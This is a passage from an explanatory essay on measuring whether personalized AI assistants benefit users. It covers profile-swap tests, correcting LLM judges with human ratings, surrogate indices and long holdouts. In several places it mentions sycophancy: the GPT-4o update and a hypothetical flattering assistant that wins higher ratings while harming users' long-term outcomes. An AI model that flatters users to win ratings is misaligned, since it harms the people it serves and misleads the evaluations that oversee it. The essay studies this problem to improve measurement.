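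Seven of the ten participants who had no time to plan kept ChatGPT's first layout, while six of the ten who had sketched their ideas beforehand built sites with several pages. Users may therefore rate a result highly only because they had nothing else in mind. The nurse would notice if her plan mentioned her knee, but she probably wouldn't notice if it used lighter weights because the model had guessed her age.

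### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update contain hardly any numbers. They don't give the size or length of the A/B test, the margin by which users preferred the update, or how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries independently confirm the outline of events, but some of their sources are anonymous, and none of the test data is public.

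Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former US government technologists three months after the withdrawal, notes that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes, arranged for anyone to verify them, or disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide whether a model is ready for release. The GPT-5 card later gave sycophancy scores but not the number of answers they were based on. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. More than 170 mental health experts helped with that work, but the figure is OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

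Meta's papers give more numbers but leave out important details. Han and colleagues removed the scales from the chart supporting their correlation of 0.95. Nie and colleagues report changes in depth of engagement without saying whether they measured depth in minutes, messages or something else.

Companies sometimes study their users' welfare. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

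None of these company accounts includes a randomized comparison of an assistant with and without memory, or of two memory systems. OpenAI must have some relevant evidence, because the memory change in the April update was among those that "looked beneficial individually". But OpenAI has not explained what the benefit was, how the company measured it, or whether it lasted.

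## What better measurement requires

A small comparison of an assistant with and without its memory takes each user less than an hour. Slower tests can then show whether the ratings predict outcomes that matter.

### One question, three answers

Suppose the nurse and 125 other users each ask a question of their own, and the same model answers it three times: with the user's profile, with no profile, and with another user's profile. Each person rates the answers from 0 to 100 in random order, without knowing which is which. The averages might look like this (the figures are invented):

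| Answer based on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | 68 |
| No profile (generic response) | 63 |
| Another user's profile | 61 |

The 5-point gap between the first two answers is the effect of personalization, including side effects such as longer answers. The 7-point gap between the user's own profile and another user's shows how much depends on having the right person's facts, because the model had a profile and the same instructions both times. Using the wrong profile lowered the score by 2 points compared with using none. If the wrong profile had scored 67, nearly all of the 5-point gain would have come from something other than knowing the user.

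Having each person rate every answer also saves money because it takes fewer participants. Some people give everything 80 and others rarely go above 50, but comparing each person's own ratings cancels out these differences in overall level. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and one person's ratings of two answers correlate at 0.5, about 126 people who rate both answers give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. If each person rated only one answer, it would take about 500 people. *PRISM-X* paid its 530 participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, a total of about £5,500. The study did not include answers based on someone else's profile.

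The choice of the other user matters a great deal. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a model sort news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
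| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None (a separate model, trained without histories) | 77.1% |

The model with the right user's history did only 2.3 points better than the model that had never seen a history. Swapping in a random user's history lowered the score by 10.1 points, but that drop overstates the value of knowing the user. Most of it came from the harm of misleading articles, since a random user usually writes about different subjects. For users absent from the training data, a person's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

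The nurse's counterpart should therefore be someone like her, perhaps another night-shift worker who wants to run but has healthy knees. A similar counterpart also helps keep the test blind, because she would immediately know that an answer mentioning a stranger's twins was written for someone else.

Developers can swap the profile in an LLM judge's prompt too. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *UXBench Pro* with queries from a Chinese AI assistant. A judge that saw no profile preferred the generic answer to the personalized one 62.5% of the time, and adding the user's true profile lowered this to 54.8%. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed only 57% of that shift, so the other 43% seems to come from the judge having any profile at all. The same comparison can test for harms such as sycophancy, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measures on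 3,298 test items with no user identity, a matching one and a mismatched one.

### How consistent the user is

Each person should see some comparisons twice, because people do not always repeat their own choices. People in *PRISM-X* were often inconsistent even within one sitting. If people choose the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, no judge can predict more than about 89% of their choices. If they repeat only 62.5%, the limit is 75%, and a judge that gets 70% right is doing very well. These limits come from the earlier formula for two annotators, applied to one person asked twice.

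The repeat should come days later, so people don't simply remember what they chose. But if the nurse's knee has healed by then, a different choice is not an inconsistency.

### Checking what a benchmark measures

Swapping profiles also tests the benchmark. In *Less Is Personal*, replacing the whole profile with another user's on six LaMP tasks lowered a quality index only from 100 to 98.0. Yet the profile's contribution to the log-probability of the user's actual answer fell by almost 90%, from 0.041 to 0.005 per token. The right profile clearly carried information about the user that the usual scores barely reflected.

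Bean and colleagues describe several other checks that psychologists use. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important aspect of what it measures. For the nurse's assistant, those tasks would include requests that have nothing to do with her knee. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores from other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with scores from tests of something else.

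The simplest model behind the last two checks, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks, treats each score as a shared capability plus its own error. If two tests each correlate at 0.8 with the capability, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. No two of Sawant's three measures of imitation correlated above 0.07. A developer can check her personalization score the same way, and should worry if it correlates more strongly with answer length than with other measures of personalization.

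### Correcting a judge with a few hundred human ratings

People can't rate every answer, but they can rate enough to show how far off a judge is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average like this:

corrected average = judge's average on the unrated answers − (judge's average − people's average, both on the rated answers)

Suppose an LLM judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 3.80 out of 5. On another 400 answers, the judge's scores average 3.75 and human ratings average 3.10. The judge's scores are 0.65 too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 3.80 − 0.65 = 3.15. This is slightly above the human average of 3.10 because the judge scored the 10,000 answers 0.05 higher than the 400.

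The margin of error depends on how much the judge's errors vary, and not on their average size:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(variance of judge's errors / 400 + variance of judge's scores / 10,000)

If the judge's errors and scores both have a standard deviation of 0.8, the result is 3.15 ± 0.08. The human ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 1, would give 3.10 ± 0.10. Adding the judge's scores to the 400 human ratings therefore gives about the same precision as 600 human ratings. The judge's scores alone would have given 3.80 ± 0.02, a narrow interval around the wrong value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that such uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial.

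An LLM judge adds more information when its ratings correlate more strongly with people's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), which makes each human rating as informative as about 1.5 ratings without the judge. The best judge of personalized replies in Zhang and colleagues' study had a correlation of only 0.376. With that judge, 400 human ratings would be as informative as at most about 465 without it.

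With a judge that poor, the basic formula can even give a wider interval than human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing a weight for the judge:

people's average + weight × (judge's average on the unrated answers − judge's average on the rated ones)

A weight of 1 gives 3.15 again, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge and gives 3.10.

The correction works only if the 400 answers are a fair sample of the rest and the developer finishes adjusting the judge before she uses those answers. If she revises the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 400 ratings, its errors will look smaller than they are and the interval will be too narrow. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes this risk.

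Each version of the assistant needs its own human ratings. Suppose the 3.80 is a personalized assistant's score and is 0.65 too high, while the generic assistant's score of 3.50 is only 0.20 too high. The true averages are then 3.15 and 3.30, so the generic assistant is better. If the developer subtracts 0.65 from both scores, she gets 3.15 and 2.85 and wrongly picks the personalized assistant.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind on real biology questions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.38 at telling one model's right answers from its wrong ones, but only 0.09 with another model's answers. Using the same correction for two models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

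For personalization, the 400 ratings should come from the users the answers were written for. If outsiders supply them, the method will accurately estimate what outsiders think rather than what those users think. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also suggests collecting more human ratings on the kinds of answer whose ratings the judge predicts poorly. Even then, the method corrects only the average, so the developer can't use it to find out which of two plans this nurse would prefer.

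### Counting how often the offline winner wins

Even correct ratings may not predict live results. To find out whether they do, a company has to compare many pairs of versions offline, record which version in each pair did better, and count how often that version also won its A/B test.

Suppose the offline winner also won live in 14 of 20 pairs, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%, and random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side would take about 320 pairs, nearly three times Amazon's 114. The uncertainty is greater if the same versions appear in several pairs, as they do when seven versions are all compared with one another to make 21 pairs.

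Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that the usual evidence for an offline test does not show that a small improvement in its score predicts an improvement for users. That evidence is usually that a judge agrees with people about individual answers, or that a benchmark ranks very different models correctly. To learn whether small improvements are predictive, a company needs a record of how past changes affected both offline scores and live results.

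Noise in that record can make a real link look weaker. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives an example in which true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in true live effects. But noise accounts for 20% of the variation in the measured offline effects and half of it in the measured live ones, so the measured offline effects explain only 24% of the variation in the measured live effects (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). A company that knows how noisy its tests are can correct for the noise.

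Noise can also create a link between two measurements when both come from the same users. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic people, it will have both more thumbs-up ratings and more return visits, even if the two versions are identical. A simple remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the effect on ratings in one half and the effect on return visits in the other. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in its report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

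Even a strong link between offline and online results would let a company skip few A/B tests. Suppose the company in Schultzberg's example skips a test only when the chance of a wrong decision is at most 5%. By his formula, a change would have to raise the offline score by about 3.8 percentage points to go live without a test, and the average change raises it by 0.5. About 7% of changes would qualify, and the company could reject another 2 or 3% without a test, leaving about 90% to be tested. When he applied the method to 183 real changes from the archive of the news site Upworthy, the link was weak and every change needed an A/B test.

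A company that skips tests should still run them on a random sample of the changes it would have released untested. Otherwise, high scores could stop predicting good results without anyone noticing.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from Meta, where Li and colleagues fixed their offline method before comparing its predictions with the results of eight later experiments on an assistant, which included 113 comparisons between versions. In their method, a model predicts whether users will return within six hours, and a formula fitted to earlier A/B tests converts the model's scores into predicted changes in engagement.

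The full method had an F1 score of 81.1%, which combines the share of its confident predictions that were right with the share of significant live differences it caught. The prediction model's raw score reached only 34.3% and pointed in the wrong direction 31 times, while the full method never did. Fitting scores to past experiments can therefore make them much better at predicting live results, although eight experiments is a small sample and agreement was weaker between versions of similar capability. The method predicts engagement over seven days, so it can't show whether users were better off.

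The same record can help a company choose what to measure live. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni et al., 2023) combines several quick measures into a weighted sum, using past A/B tests to set the weights. The nurse's developer might combine thumbs-up ratings, completed workouts and return visits to predict how many users will still be exercising in six months. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) adds that a large experiment should also use the long-term measure itself, and that the proxy's weight should depend on its quality.

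A measure that has predicted an outcome in the past can stop predicting it once a company starts acting on the measure. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60. If the platform then notifies everyone every seven days, use on day 7 will rise without necessarily changing use on day 60.

### Forecasting benefit from early signs

Medical researchers often have to judge a drug before they know whether patients live longer, so they use an early sign, or surrogate, such as blood pressure. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates: once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict the later outcome.

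*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives two requirements for using an early sign in place of a later outcome. The treatment's entire effect on the outcome must pass through the early sign, and no hidden factor may influence both the sign and the outcome. A motivated user, for example, may rate every plan highly and also recover well, which would make high ratings look more beneficial than they are.

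One early sign rarely captures everything, so the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several into a surrogate index. If S stands for the early signs, X for the user's background and Y for the later outcome, the index is the average outcome among earlier users with the same signs and background:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The developer could estimate this from last year's users, run a two-week A/B test, and compute everyone's index. The forecast long-term effect is the average index in the group with the new version minus the average in the group with the old one. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method:

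- Assignment to the two versions is effectively random.
- The early signs and background together satisfy Prentice's criterion.
- People with the same signs and background have the same average outcome in the old data as in the new experiment.

If the second assumption fails, the forecast can have the wrong sign, a problem statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a more flattering version raises ratings by 0.3 points, and each extra point was associated with 2 units of long-term benefit among earlier users. The forecast is 0.3 × 2 = +0.6 units. But if flattery persuades people to train too hard, which directly reduces their long-term benefit by 1.0 unit, the true effect is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 units.

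Data from more users would make the forecast more precise, but it would still be wrong. Recording another early sign could correct it. If the developer also recorded how many people trained through pain, and that measure captured the whole 1.0 unit of harm, the index would forecast −0.4. But she would know to record this only if she already suspected the harm.

Surrogates do fairly well in commercial use. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of Netflix data to forecast results at 63 days. The forecasts led to the same statistical conclusions as the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time. That figure may be high partly because many changes have no detectable effect at either point. The forecasts identified only 65–79% of the changes that clearly succeeded at 63 days.

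Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought that effects rarely change sign over time, and that published accounts exaggerate how often this happens because reversals are more interesting. They found that the early value of a long-term measure, such as use in the first week, is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value.

This helps a company forecast engagement, but it is weaker evidence about welfare. Use in the first week is the same kind of measure as use in the sixth month, whereas a rating in the first week is quite different from a healthy knee a year later. The participants' list of exceptions also included changes to content quality, and an assistant becoming more flattering seems closer to those than to an ordinary layout change.

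### Holdouts that ask how people are

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that no one can validate a surrogate index without running at least some long experiments. For the nurse's assistant, that could mean keeping some users on the old memory system for six months or a year and surveying both them and users of the new one. The surveys should cover general well-being and what people wanted from the assistant, such as whether they can now run ten kilometres.

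Surveying people both before the experiment and at its end can halve the number of participants needed. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 3,200 people per group instead of 6,300.

The company should recruit these people before assigning them to a version, and survey them even if they stop using the assistant. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and the other 100 at 3, for an average of 6.6. If the new version drives away those 100 without changing anyone's rating, a survey of the remaining users will show an average of 7.0.

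The difference between the two versions also needs to stay the same throughout the experiment. Companies often keep updating the new version during a long experiment, so after a year the result reflects a series of changes and may not apply to any one of them. A personalized assistant also changes as it learns about its users. That learning is part of what the experiment should measure, but it makes the cause of any effect harder to identify.

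### Privacy, cost, speed and access

Realistic tests of personalization need users' real histories, which may mention illnesses, debts and other people. Hong and colleagues reduced each user to seven broad categories, such as age group and type of region, scanned the text for twelve kinds of identifying detail, and had a model rewrite every query. These steps protect people's privacy but may also remove details the test needs.

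*Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) asked 15 people whether a real reply or a model's imitation sounded more like the speaker. When the model had worked from the original conversation, 7 chose the real reply and 5 the imitation. When it had worked from a version with the informal style and demographic clues removed, 14 chose the real reply and none chose the imitation. The sample is tiny, and the order of the two replies changed between the conditions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

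A safer design leaves the history in the user's own account and sends researchers only the ratings. This works for comparing a personalized answer with a generic one. Comparing it with an answer based on another person's profile is harder, because that answer could reveal the other person's private information. That person would have to consent, or the researchers would have to invent a similar profile. People who agree to take part may also care less about privacy than most. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the acceptability of personalization at 74 out of 100 when it used information they had actively provided, compared with 53 for methods that infer things about them.

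The early steps are inexpensive for a company with millions of users, though not for a student. A few thousand pounds would pay for a comparison of three answers or several hundred human ratings. Long holdouts cost much more because engineers have to maintain an old version, and some users also miss out on improvements.

Speed is the more serious problem. Facebook needed about a year to discover that more selective notifications had increased the time people spent on the site. OpenAI replaced its GG version of ChatGPT after only about a month, so a year-long experiment would produce results for a product that no longer existed. The experiment would still show which early signs had predicted benefit, and the company could use those signs to judge later versions. This works best for changes of the same kind, since signs that predict benefit from changes to memory may not do so for changes to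 tone.

Only the companies can randomly assign millions of users to different versions, and they decide what to publish. But outside researchers could pay ChatGPT users to switch memory on or off at random for several months and survey them, much as the studies of social media feeds paid people to change their settings. Such a study couldn't test a memory system before its release, or separate its effect from those of other updates during the study. Companies could also publish how often the version that scored higher offline did better with live users, along with the number of pairs of versions compared and the size of the effects, without revealing anything about individual users.
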